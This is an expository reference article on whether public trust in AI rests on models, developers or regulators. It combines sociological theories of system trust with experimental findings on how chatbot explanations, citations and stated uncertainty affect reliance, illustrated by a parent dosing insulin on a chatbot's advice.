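# Whether public trust in advanced AI attaches to models, developers, or regulators

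## What would it mean for trust to attach to a model, a developer or a regulator?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on AI systems whose workings they cannot check. Psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers all study it, and they disagree about what people trust. It could be the model, meaning the AI system a person deals with, such as the one behind a chatbot; the developer, the company that trains and sells the model; or the regulator, any public body with power to set or enforce rules on AI. The difference matters because people who accept a chatbot's answers on the assumption that somebody has checked it are exposed without knowing it if oversight is weak. Strong oversight, meanwhile, may do little to change the behaviour of people who go only by how good the answers look.

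Suppose a father finds one evening that his daughter, who has type 1 diabetes, has a high glucose reading of 310 mg/dL. Her clinic has closed, so he types the number into a chatbot and asks what to do. It recommends a correction dose, an extra injection of rapid-acting insulin to lower her glucose, and he gives it. Rapid-acting insulin works for several hours, so adding this dose to the one he gave her with supper could push her blood glucose dangerously low.

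The father is invented, but such replies are common. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) put simulated questions of this kind to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and counted the replies that recommended an immediate dose without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. On the plainest questions, the rate ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 98 per cent for the consumer version of ChatGPT. They did not test whether parents would act on such replies.

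Several things could have led the father to act on the chatbot's reply about insulin. He may have trusted the answer itself because it was fluent and roughly matched what a nurse once told him. He may have trusted the model because it had answered his questions for two years without an obvious mistake. He may have trusted the company, thinking that a firm of that size would not let its product give dangerous advice. He may have assumed that the law forbids unsafe products of this sort and that some official had looked at this one. Or he may have had none of these thoughts and asked out of habit, since he asks the chatbot about everything.

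Users mention most of these grounds for trust. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 people who had used health apps. Their trust depended on, among other things, endorsements from health professionals or regulators, their opinion of technology companies, and whether the output seemed reasonable. The group was small and young, so the interviews show that these grounds exist but give little evidence of how common each one is.

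### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust means accepting vulnerability to someone or something because one expects it to do what one needs. This is close to the usual sociological definition, which Frederiksen's *Trust* (2017) gives as making oneself vulnerable to another's possibly harmful actions while expecting no harm. Reliance means acting on an output, whatever one thinks of its source. Trustworthiness means the qualities that would make trust well placed, whether or not anyone trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property.

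In these terms, the father relied on the reply, since he gave the injection. Whether he also trusted anything depends on his state of mind. He may know none of the facts about the chatbot, the company or the law that determine whether trust would have been well placed.

People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. Suppose a father thinks chatbots are unreliable but gives his daughter the dose one suggests, because nobody answers the clinic's emergency line and she feels worse by the minute. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists convenience, an employer's orders, the cost of switching and the lack of any alternative among the reasons people use a technology, none of which requires trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study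 of moral advice whose participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements to a similar degree after hearing from either.

Now suppose he thinks well of the chatbot and would have followed its advice, but his sister, a nurse, is in the next room, so he asks her instead. He trusts the chatbot without relying on it. Trust in this sense is a readiness to depend on something, and a person can have that readiness without ever acting on it.

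Trustworthiness varies independently of both, and can do so even within a single product. When Healey and colleagues added a recent injection or meal to the question, the dangerous omission became very rare in all four models they tested that way. So a father who mentions supper gets a reply he could safely trust on this point, even if he is suspicious and ignores it, while one who leaves supper out may trust a reply that does not deserve it. For this reason Hardin, a political theorist whom both Frederiksen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite, treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X, so "He trusts the chatbot" is incomplete without what he trusts it to do.

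Other writers use these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, uses "actual trust" for what is called trustworthiness here. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further element, and what that element is directly affects whether a model can be an object of trust at all.

### Whether anyone can trust a model

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that nobody can trust a model, at least in the way people trust one another. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their good will, not just their dependable habits. Hardin held that it requires believing that the other person has made the truster's interests part of their own. A model has no good will and no motive to serve anyone, so on either account it is the wrong sort of thing to trust. People can rely on it as they rely on an alarm clock, but an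 alarm clock that fails only disappoints them, whereas a friend who fails them on purpose betrays them. If this is right, the father's trust could only have gone to people, such as those who built the chatbot or those meant to supervise its builders.

Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dispute Baier's account even for trust between people, pointing out that we trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well. Everett and colleagues distinguish the philosophical question from the psychological question of whether people treat AI systems as things that can be trusted. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes people's relationship to AI as partly like their relationship to other people and partly like their relationship to social systems.

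The definition of trust given above does not require good will, so whether people trust the model is an empirical question. Baier's contrast between disappointment and betrayal is still a useful clue. If a father is disappointed in the chatbot but feels betrayed by the company, that suggests his trust lay with the company.

### What developers and regulators do

Before release, a developer chooses the training data, trains the model, tests it and decides how it should handle risky requests. For example, the developer decides whether the chatbot should ask about the last injection when a user asks about high blood glucose. After release, the developer can watch for failures, change the model or withdraw it. The model produced the reply on the father's screen, but the reply also resulted from choices that people at the company had made months earlier.

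Regulators mostly act on companies and their products, and hardly ever on a single reply. Some review a product before anyone may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for many medical devices. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its software, which lets clinicians deploy AI agents for certain care tasks. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a language model. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that the FDA leaves general chatbots unregulated, and that ChatGPT Health in particular has no legitimate commitment to safeguard its users. If so, a father who assumes that an official has examined the chatbot is trusting a regulator for work it has not done.

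The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models but does not require a licence before release. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models must notify it when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office spent the first year that these duties applied collecting information and discussing compliance with companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had enforcement powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

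Official language tends to merge these separate actors into the product. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) traces how debates about privacy and online platforms tied trust to companies, which have legal identities and can bear legal duties, and how talk of "trustworthy AI" then moved it to the system itself. Angel objects that this shift narrows the idea of vulnerability. It covers the father's vulnerability to a wrong dose but leaves out his vulnerability to how the company might use its market power and its influence over what citizens believe.

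### The ambiguity of "trust in AI"

Surveys often measure "trust in AI" with several statements and report one score. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 whether AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use, then combined the ratings into a trust index. A respondent who gives 5 for accuracy, 1 for the effect on people and 3 for safety has the same average as one who gives 1, 5 and 3. The same score could therefore describe someone who follows a chatbot's advice about insulin but wishes it had never been built, and someone who welcomes AI but doesn't believe its answers.

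Trust can also mean believing in someone's good intentions. A questionnaire in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes statements about the system's competence and honesty, along with one that it "was developed with good intentions". The grammatical subject of that last statement is the AI system, but respondents who agree with it are also judging the developer, whereas a rating of accuracy is most naturally a rating of the model.

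Judgements about AI's effects on society are broader still. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) use a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They point out that it measures neither personal use nor willingness to hand over a decision. The father might consult a chatbot daily, refuse to let it control his daughter's insulin pump, and think AI bad for humanity. That last view may also depend on whether he expects governments to keep AI in check, in which case his answer about AI would partly reflect his opinion of regulators. Flanders and Nungsari conclude that researchers should separate trust in a system's competence from trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators.

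Even careful scales can mix trust with the conditions that would increase it. Lai and colleagues' ten-item measure for China includes three items stating that the respondent would trust AI tools more if the tools explained how they work, explained their outputs or gave sources. Someone who hardly trusts chatbots could agree strongly with all three, which would raise their trust score. Everett and colleagues propose replacing "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" Finding where trust attaches also requires a question about who develops or regulates the AI.

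### Three working tests

Three tests help to sort the evidence. They are this reference's own working tests, and they have no standing in the research literature.

The rating test asks whether people rate the model, the developer and the regulator differently when researchers ask about each by name. If the father gives the chatbot a high mark and its maker a low one, he at least has separate opinions of them. Lai and colleagues found both separation and spillover when they interviewed students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One interviewee held people and platforms responsible for harmful outputs. Another distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, so a complaint about companies had become distrust of the product. The test is limited because people can give distinct ratings on request but not use them when making a decision,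 such as the father's when he is holding the syringe.

The reliance test comes closer to conduct, because it measures whether a change in trust in one object changes how far people rely on the model. A researcher could tell the father that the company concealed a failed safety test, or that a regulator has examined the chatbot, and see whether he still gives the dose. The test needs a change in trust because some people trust most things readily, and their high ratings for both regulators and chatbots would not show a link between the two. Officials already assume that such a link exists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* credits the AI Act with giving people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology". If the father's reliance did not change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the news may not have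 altered his opinion of the company, or it may have done so while habit and a closed clinic kept him using the chatbot.

The failure test is to see which object loses trust when something goes wrong. If the second injection puts his daughter in hospital, the father might drop that chatbot for a rival, give up everything the company sells, conclude that nobody in government was watching, or blame himself for not mentioning supper. Blame alone does not reliably show where trust was placed. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who, they allege, followed ChatGPT's advice about her epilepsy medicine. Because the family cannot sue a model, their choice of defendant does not reveal whom the woman had trusted.

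Failure can also expose trust that nobody had noticed. A parent who never thought about the FDA may learn, after a chatbot fails, that the agency had not reviewed it, and feel let down because he had taken its protection for granted. Sociologists who write about system trust, meaning trust that an impersonal arrangement such as money or medicine will work, have long been interested in this kind of unexamined dependence.

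## What do sociological accounts of system trust say people rely on?

Few people can check the water they drink or the aircraft they board, yet most drink and fly without much thought. Sociologists who study system trust ask how people do this and what they rely on. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, raised the question around 1900 in his work on money. According to Frederiksen, Simmel thought that people who accept a coin rely on the government that vouches for its value and on strangers who will later take it from them, and put very little trust in the coin itself.

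Later sociologists asked the same question about medicine, air travel and the law. Niklas Luhmann thought people rely on a system's internal controls, while Anthony Giddens thought they rely on the knowledge behind the system and the people who represent it. Susan Shapiro looked at those who police the system, and Lynne Zucker thought trust has several sources that can substitute for one another. They all wrote long before the public used chatbots, so applying their accounts to a father who gives his daughter insulin on a chatbot's advice takes some interpretation.

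### Trust as a way to cope with complexity

Luhmann, whose book on trust came out in German in 1968, started from the fact that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can think through. He writes in *Trust and Power* that someone with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning. People who trust "prune the future", in his phrase, by acting as though many of the bad possibilities had gone away. Keymolen (2016), in *Trust on the Line*, a philosophical study of trust on the internet, stresses that trust makes uncertainty bearable without removing it.

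Distrust also narrows the possibilities, but it takes more effort because a distrustful person has to investigate. A father who trusts the reply would read it and prepare the injection, while a distrustful father would first find out how long rapid-acting insulin works, estimate how much of the supper dose is still active, and subtract it.

Luhmann thought that trust between individuals grows in small steps. Someone lends a neighbour a ladder, gets it back, and next time lends her the car. Nobody in a modern society can do this with everyone they depend on, so people extend their trust to systems. Luhmann's examples include a man who relies on others to know how his car's engine works and how to treat his gastritis. He has never tested these people and may never meet them. He relies on the system to work, and because he cannot inspect it, he also relies on its internal controls. In a hospital,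 these would include the pharmacist who queries an odd prescription and the managers who can suspend a doctor.

If the father's trust is system trust in this sense, it rests on a vague belief that somebody, perhaps the developer's testers or a government inspector, has arranged to catch wrong doses before they reach him. He need not know who. People who trust this way are unlikely to have clear views about developers or regulators while things go well. News that the controls had failed would probably shake their trust, even if their own chatbot had never given them a bad answer.

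The idea that trust grows in small steps could also mean that the father trusts the model itself by the time he asks about insulin. Suppose he asked the chatbot about recipes first, then about his tax return, then about a rash, much as he would gradually come to trust a new neighbour. He could judge the recipe by tasting it, but he cannot judge an insulin dose by its results until his daughter has taken it.

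### Confidence, trust and blame

Luhmann's 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* separates three attitudes that people often confuse. Familiarity is the background sense of living in a known world. Confidence means expecting things to go well without considering alternatives, as people do when they leave home in the morning without a weapon. Trust, in the essay's narrower sense, means choosing one course over another while aware that somebody may let you down, as when parents hire a babysitter. Luhmann adds that trust arises only where the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought, because otherwise a person is simply making a sensible calculation. The father's case meets this condition because the injection might bring a high reading down somewhat sooner, but too much insulin might put his daughter in hospital.

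When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves, while people whose trust fails have to consider that they chose badly, and may regret it. A father who considered driving to the emergency department but asked the chatbot instead would reproach himself for not driving if its advice was wrong. A father who asks the chatbot about everything, without ever thinking of it as a decision, would be more likely to ask how anyone could have allowed such a product.

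The same situation can move from one category to the other. Luhmann observed that people can see a visit to the doctor as either a risky choice or something unavoidable. He also thought that elections turn some of people's confidence in politics into trust, at least for those whose party wins. A line under the chatbot's reply telling users to consult a doctor could have a similar effect. It reminds the father that he has an alternative, so if he goes ahead and harm follows, he may feel that part of the blame has passed from the company to him. This complicates the failure test, because whom he blames depends partly on whether he thinks he had a choice, whatever he was relying on.

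Luhmann also expected that people who lose confidence in a system they cannot leave would feel alienated and complain but carry on taking part, whereas people who lose trust would hold back, for example by investing less or putting off early medical treatment. Someone could therefore have a low opinion of how governments oversee AI and still use a chatbot every day without contradiction. Luhmann noted, too, that people with a poor view of "the bureaucracy" or big business often speak well of their own bank or doctor. He thought that such good experiences might protect a system against a general loss of confidence, but he also feared a vicious circle in which the loss of confidence and the loss of trust feed each other.

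### Giddens on expert systems

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Giddens agreed with Luhmann that confidence and trust differ but disagreed about how. He objected that Luhmann had tied trust to moments when a person consciously weighs alternatives. For Giddens, trust is a type of confidence and usually a continuous state. He also rejected Luhmann's claim that people who refrain from acting run no risk. The insulin case supports him here, since untreated high glucose can become dangerous. The father runs a risk whether he injects or waits, even if he has not thought about it.

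Keymolen thinks Giddens read Luhmann too strictly. On her reading, Luhmann allowed that people can trust carelessly or out of routine, as long as the disappointment depended on their own earlier behaviour, even if they realise this only afterwards. Luhmann's essay partly supports both readings, because it tests both whether the person considered alternatives and whether the bad outcome depended on what the person did. By the first test, a habitual chatbot user who considered no alternative is not trusting. By the second she is, because she had an alternative and may later blame herself for not using it. Since so much chatbot use is habitual, the choice of test affects how many users should be described as trusting.

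Giddens thought people place much of their trust in knowledge. He used the term "expert systems" for the bodies of technical and professional expertise that shape everyday surroundings, and classed them, along with money, as abstract systems. His example was his own staircase, which he climbed without fear though he knew little about how architects and builders work. He had to trust their competence to some degree, but he put his faith mainly in the expert knowledge they applied. He accordingly defined trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, where that confidence expresses faith either in someone's honour or love, or in the correctness of technical principles that the truster does not understand.

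This adds another possible object of trust to the model, the developer and the regulator, because the father may be trusting medicine. If so, he supposes that there is a right way to calculate a correction dose, that doctors worked it out long ago, and that the chatbot has somehow absorbed it. He would see the model as a channel for medical knowledge, much like a textbook, and might have no opinion about the company. Giddens traced such respect for technical knowledge partly to schools, which teach children science as a set of settled principles and leave its disputes for later. He added that this respect usually comes mixed with scepticism, and that people strike a practical bargain between the two.

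Regulators have only a small part in this account. Giddens agreed that agencies that license machines and watch over aircraft manufacturers protect the public, but his main point was that lay people still have to take expert systems partly on faith. A reader of Luhmann would expect a scandal at the regulator to disturb the father, because it would undermine the controls he assumed were working. A reader of Giddens would expect it to disturb him less, unless it also made him doubt the knowledge the chatbot drew on.

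### Access points

Giddens called trust in an abstract system a faceless commitment, in contrast to facework commitments, which people sustain by meeting one another. Both kinds are involved at access points, such as a doctor's surgery or an aircraft cabin, where lay people meet a system's representatives. Everyone there knows that they are really trusting the system, but the representative's manner still matters a good deal. Giddens suspected that the deliberate calm of cabin crew reassures passengers about as much as any number of safety statistics.

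Keymolen, who is afraid of flying, describes system trust from her experience as a passenger. She knew the statistics and the airline's record, and she knew that sensible people fly all the time. She still watched the flight attendants for signs of nerves, and her anxiety returned when they drew the curtain across their part of the cabin. She also argues that visible checks reassure people, as when the crew make sure that the doors are shut and the luggage is stowed. Luhmann neglected this because he concentrated on controls inside the system.

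Giddens borrowed the distinction between what professionals do in front of the public and what they do backstage from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Experts work backstage partly to concentrate, but also because patients who saw every mistake on the ward would trust the staff less. Systems are therefore most vulnerable at access points, where the public meets the experts. Someone who has had several bad encounters may become cynical or, if she can, stop relying on the experts altogether. Giddens gives the example of a woman who learns to fix her boiler herself after heating engineers repeatedly fail to do it.

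A chatbot is probably both an access point and part of the expert system, which changes how Giddens's argument works. It is an access point because the father uses it to reach medical knowledge that he could not use unaided, and its replies have the courteous, unhurried and assured manner that Giddens described. But it also belongs to the expert system because it generates the advice it delivers, whereas a nurse on a telephone line passes on knowledge that others produced and stored elsewhere.

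For Giddens, an access point reminds people that fallible human beings operate the system. It also lets them blame a mistake on an individual instead of the system. If a nurse forgets to ask about the supper dose, the father can conclude that she was careless and go on trusting medicine, because an expert can make a mistake even when the underlying knowledge is sound. He cannot so easily separate a chatbot's mistake from the system behind it, because the same model answers many other parents, and an omission like the one that Healey and colleagues counted can recur in most of its replies. One bad encounter with a chatbot may therefore be better evidence about the whole system than one bad encounter with a nurse.

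A reassuring manner is also weaker grounds for trust when no human is present. A nurse who sounds calm has a licence and a reputation to lose, so she has reason to show doubt or fetch someone if she is unsure. Nobody on the other side of the chat window is in that position. The developer shaped the tone of the replies during training, so to the extent that the tone wins the father's trust, the company has done the facework without anyone meeting him.

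People who want a human to trust may look beyond the AI system itself, perhaps to a doctor who recommends an app or a chief executive who is persuasive on television. That would fit the interviews by Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, whose participants cared about endorsements from health professionals. But Giddens allowed that people can trust some abstract systems without meeting anyone who represents them, and most people have never met anyone from the waterworks. A user who regards a chatbot as he regards the tap will not be troubled by the absence of a human, but if he regards it as he would a nurse, the manner of its replies should affect him even when their content is the same.

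### Three sources of trust

Zucker, an American sociologist, classified trust by what produces it. In *Production of Trust* (1986), a study of the United States between 1840 and 1920, she argued that immigration, internal migration and many business failures had disrupted older ways of establishing trust, and that formal institutions grew up to replace them. In Frederiksen's summary, she identified three kinds of trust. Process-based trust comes from past dealings or reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, judged by traits such as age or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures, such as professions, bureaucracies and legal regulation, that help strangers know what to expect of each other.

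In the insulin case, these sources lead to trust in different objects. Two years of good answers would give the father process-based trust in the model, and the developer's good reputation would give him the same kind of trust in the developer. Similarity is harder to apply because a chatbot has no age or ethnicity, but a developer has a home country, and a user might accept a chatbot from an American company and refuse one from a Chinese company. If the father relies on the chatbot because he believes the law requires somebody to test it, his trust is institution-based and depends on the regulator.

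Zucker's historical argument also suggests how one source of trust might replace another. Trust from past dealings does not spread far beyond the people involved, so a society of strangers needs institutions. Where institutions are missing, people have to rely on their own experience and on judgements about who resembles them. Users who go mainly by a chatbot's record may therefore still consider regulation important, and may be relying on the record because it is the only evidence they have.

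### The guardians of trust

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Shapiro (1987), another American sociologist, asked what happens when people have to rely on agents they do not know and cannot watch, such as the managers of a pension fund. Mark Granovetter had argued that trust in economic life comes more from personal relations than from general morality or arrangements such as contracts. Shapiro complained that his discussion did not define trust, and she focused on dealings that personal relations do not reach.

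In these dealings, Shapiro argued, societies appoint guardians of trust. They restrict who may enter an occupation, set procedures, employ inspectors and auditors, and provide insurance. Each measure builds some distrust of the agent into the rules. But the guardians are agents too, and the public can't monitor an auditor any better than it can monitor the firm being audited. Appointing more guardians to watch the first ones raises the same problem. Shapiro thought the arrangement could even make things worse, because it creates new positions that people can abuse and because societies tend to respond to failures of trust by extending more trust.

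For the father, trust in a regulator would add to trust in the developer, not replace it. He would rely on a model that the company tested, on officials who enforce the rules, and on courts that interpret the law behind them. Officials also learn much of what they know from the company, since the documents that the European Commission's AI Office can demand are the developer's own. A regulator who relies on those documents is trusting the developer on the public's behalf, though it can punish the developer for lying.

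If Shapiro is right, we should expect people to call for a new watchdog after an AI scandal, even when an existing one has just failed. The argument leaves open where the chain of oversight ends. The watchdogs may watch each other in a circle, with courts correcting regulators and journalists embarrassing both. Or most people may at some point stop asking who checks the watchdogs. A father who says "they must have checked it" without asking who "they" are has something close to Luhmann's confidence.

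### Public trust as trust in regulation

Bran Knowles and John Richards apply these ideas to AI most directly in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). They argue that public trust in AI depends much more on a working system of regulation than on the features of particular models. They disagree with researchers who hope to win trust by making individual systems more accurate, fair and explainable.

That research mostly borrows a model of trust between colleagues at work, in which one person judges another's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides to accept a risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards think this model does not fit the public at any stage. Ordinary people cannot assess a system's trustworthiness, and often do not know they are dealing with AI. They cannot decide to accept risks they do not understand, and in many cases they cannot act on a decision. Knowles and Richards write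 that the general public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". For example, a job applicant screened by an automated filter has not adopted AI and has no practical way to refuse it.

Knowles and Richards argue that people can relate to AI only as an abstraction, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the wider arrangement that sets and enforces rules for the companies that make or use AI, not the companies themselves. Drawing on Giddens, they say such an institution needs signs that people can read, such as a doctor's white coat; norms, which the public sees at work when someone who breaks them faces consequences; and people with enough power to impose the rules, who are themselves subject to checks.

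Knowles and Richards conclude that the public distrusts AI because it senses that these assurances are missing, and that its ignorance of how the systems work has little to do with it. People need the "sanction of authority" of the title, meaning the approval of expert auditors from outside the company. Developers would document how they built and tested a system in a form that auditors could use, and past decisions would accumulate like case law. The people who represent AI would build trust by visible conduct, for example by announcing publicly that they had found and withdrawn a harmful system. Knowles and Richards advise against explaining a model's inner workings to the public, because such explanations may imply that the public is supposed to do the checking.

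The father should not have to understand how a model arrives at a dose. He needs to know that someone competent has examined the model and has the authority to stop the company from offering it. This is a persuasive account of what he is owed, because it allows for the limits of his knowledge and leaves the checking to people who are able to do it.

Knowles and Richards's theory is less secure as an account of what people actually trust, because they did not test it on anyone. They also wrote when the AI that most people encountered was hidden inside other services, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The father, by contrast, knows he is using a chatbot, chose it himself, and can compare its answers with a rival's. Their argument applies better to the software an insurer uses to decide whether to pay for his daughter's glucose monitor.

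Knowles and Richards claim that the public has no good reason to trust AI without enforceable rules, and that public trust will arise only once such rules are in place. If millions of people happily rely on unregulated chatbots, that may show the second claim is wrong while making the first more pressing. They also hold that when people see the AI systems around them as untrustworthy, the institution has failed. If so, a scandal at one company should damage trust in AI generally. Someone whose trust came from good experiences with a single chatbot should react more narrowly, and might just switch products.

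### Is trusting AI a category mistake?

Baier's and Hardin's accounts already count against the idea that people can trust a model, and some writers hold that no account of trust allows it. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), sorts theories of trust into three groups and argues that AI fits none of them properly. Affective theories, including Baier's, rule out trust in AI for the reason already given. Normative theories define trusting people as holding them to what they ought to do, and nobody can hold a machine responsible. Rational theories require only a well-founded prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan considers such a prediction mere reliance rather than trust. He also objects to the word "trust" on practical grounds, because it encourages people to think of AI as human and draws attention away from those who build and use it.

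In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relation between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do, and that software is not a peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because developers can build these systems so that their owners remain accountable for them. Knowles and Richards cite her to support their view that the public need not trust individual systems, although they still speak of public trust in AI as an institution.

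One reply is that people who say they trust an AI system really mean that they trust the people behind it. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka held this view about systems in general. According to Frederiksen, he thought that trust in an institution's procedures is always, in the end, trust in the people we expect to follow them. Similarly, Luhmann noted, in writing about personal trust, that an employee who merely carries out a supervisor's order gains little trust by it, because observers do not see the act as freely chosen. A model that gives careful answers because a company trained it to do so resembles that employee, so on this reasoning the credit should go to the company. If this is right, Ryan and the father do not really disagree, because when the father says "I trust it", he means that he trusts the people behind it.

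The people behind a system can be hard to identify. Luhmann also warned that the more causes contribute to a technological outcome, the harder it becomes to say who originated it. The father might be unable to name the company's testers or the doctors whose writings went into the training data, or even to say whether such people exist. Anyone who claims that the father trusts these people has to explain how he can trust people he has never thought of.

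Another reply is that people do treat the system itself as a social partner, whatever philosophers say they should do. Nass, Steuer and Tauber, in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings. Their computers were far cruder than a modern chatbot. This reply settles only the psychological question, so Ryan could agree with it. But if it is right, a father who feels that the chatbot has been kind to him for two years may trust it as he would a person.

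The second branch of Giddens's definition avoids the dispute because it requires only faith in technical principles. A person can therefore trust a model without imagining that it cares, but cannot expect it to answer for an error. For that, the father would have to turn to the company or to whoever was supposed to be supervising it, including people he had not thought about when he picked up the syringe.

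## What do users go by when they accept an AI answer?

A father who asks a chatbot about insulin sees its reply, but not the company's tests or its dealings with regulators. He can tell whether the reply sounds certain, gives reasons, links to a source and has a friendly tone, and he can remember how earlier replies turned out. Researchers have varied several of these features in experiments and recorded what people did with the answers.

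In most of the experiments, participants answer questions with help from a chatbot set up to be wrong part of the time, and the researchers count how often people adopt its answer. A good cue would raise that rate when the chatbot is right and lower it when the chatbot is wrong. A cue that raises the rate in both cases makes people rely more on the chatbot without helping them see when they should.

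### Having an answer at all

People seem to lower their standards as soon as an answer is available, whatever it looks like. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose details that language models were likely to get wrong, and the model they used almost always answered incorrectly.

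In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another, people with AI got 10 per cent of the questions right and people without it got 28 per cent, yet average confidence was 76 with AI and 30 without. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less often, and their share of right answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. People evidently respond to stakes, but ten cents is a poor guide to how they would act when much more is at stake, such as when a parent is giving a child medicine.

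The psychologists Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In three experiments with 1,372 people, accurate advice improved scores and faulty advice lowered them below those of people without AI. Consulting the AI raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

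Participants acted reasonably in accepting the answers about films. Many people have found chatbots good at trivia, and participants had little reason to think these questions were different. They were probably relying on an opinion of chatbots they had formed before the experiment.

### Reasons and sources

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these details. Their 308 participants answered two-choice questions that most people get wrong unaided, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. The table gives the share of responses in which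 participants agreed with Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers started out higher because the questions were hard, and the wrong answer to a hard question tends to look more plausible. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources alone raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong, but adding an explanation undid most of the reduction.

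Participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Those clicks could be enough to explain the ten-point fall in agreement with wrong answers, since 45 people wrote that they had overruled Theta when the links contradicted it. Others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Some participants also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One wrong explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on self-contradictory explanations like this one than on wrong explanations that were consistent.

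The explanations in this experiment also made the answers much longer, turning a single sentence into a paragraph of up to 180 words. Because the longer answers also offered more reasons, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. Kim and colleagues suggest that models give long explanations because people prefer long answers and developers train models on people's preferences. If so, companies have been training models, intentionally or not, to write in a way that makes wrong answers more convincing.

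Citations can reassure people even when they are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers had no citations, one or five, and for part of the group the researchers swapped the real links for random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. Random links raised it less than relevant ones, and when people looked at a random link, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. But participants seldom looked, and held the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

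Chatbots can also cite authorities without linking to them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 real exchanges from two public collections of conversations. Among the checkable answers that users replied to, 31.9 per cent invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, and only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the word search also caught phrases that made no such claim and some links may have been lost from the saved records. Even so, a father who reads that "paediatric guidelines recommend" a correction dose may be reassured by guidelines he cannot easily find.

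### Certainty and warmth

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing people a language model's uncertainty lowered their confidence in their answers by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. Participants answered questions with the model's help and rated their confidence in their final answers on a five-point scale. Average confidence was 4.25 among people who saw no information about the model's uncertainty, 4.09 among those who saw an uncertainty rating for the model's whole answer, and 3.96 among those who saw a rating for each relation stated in it. These effects are modest (d = −0.23 and −0.40, where d measures a difference in standard deviations).

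*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions. This is because the scores don't identify which answers are wrong. If a system is 80 per cent confident in each of ten answers, and its scores are accurate, about two of the ten will be wrong, but a father looking up a dose could not tell from the score whether his answer is one of them.

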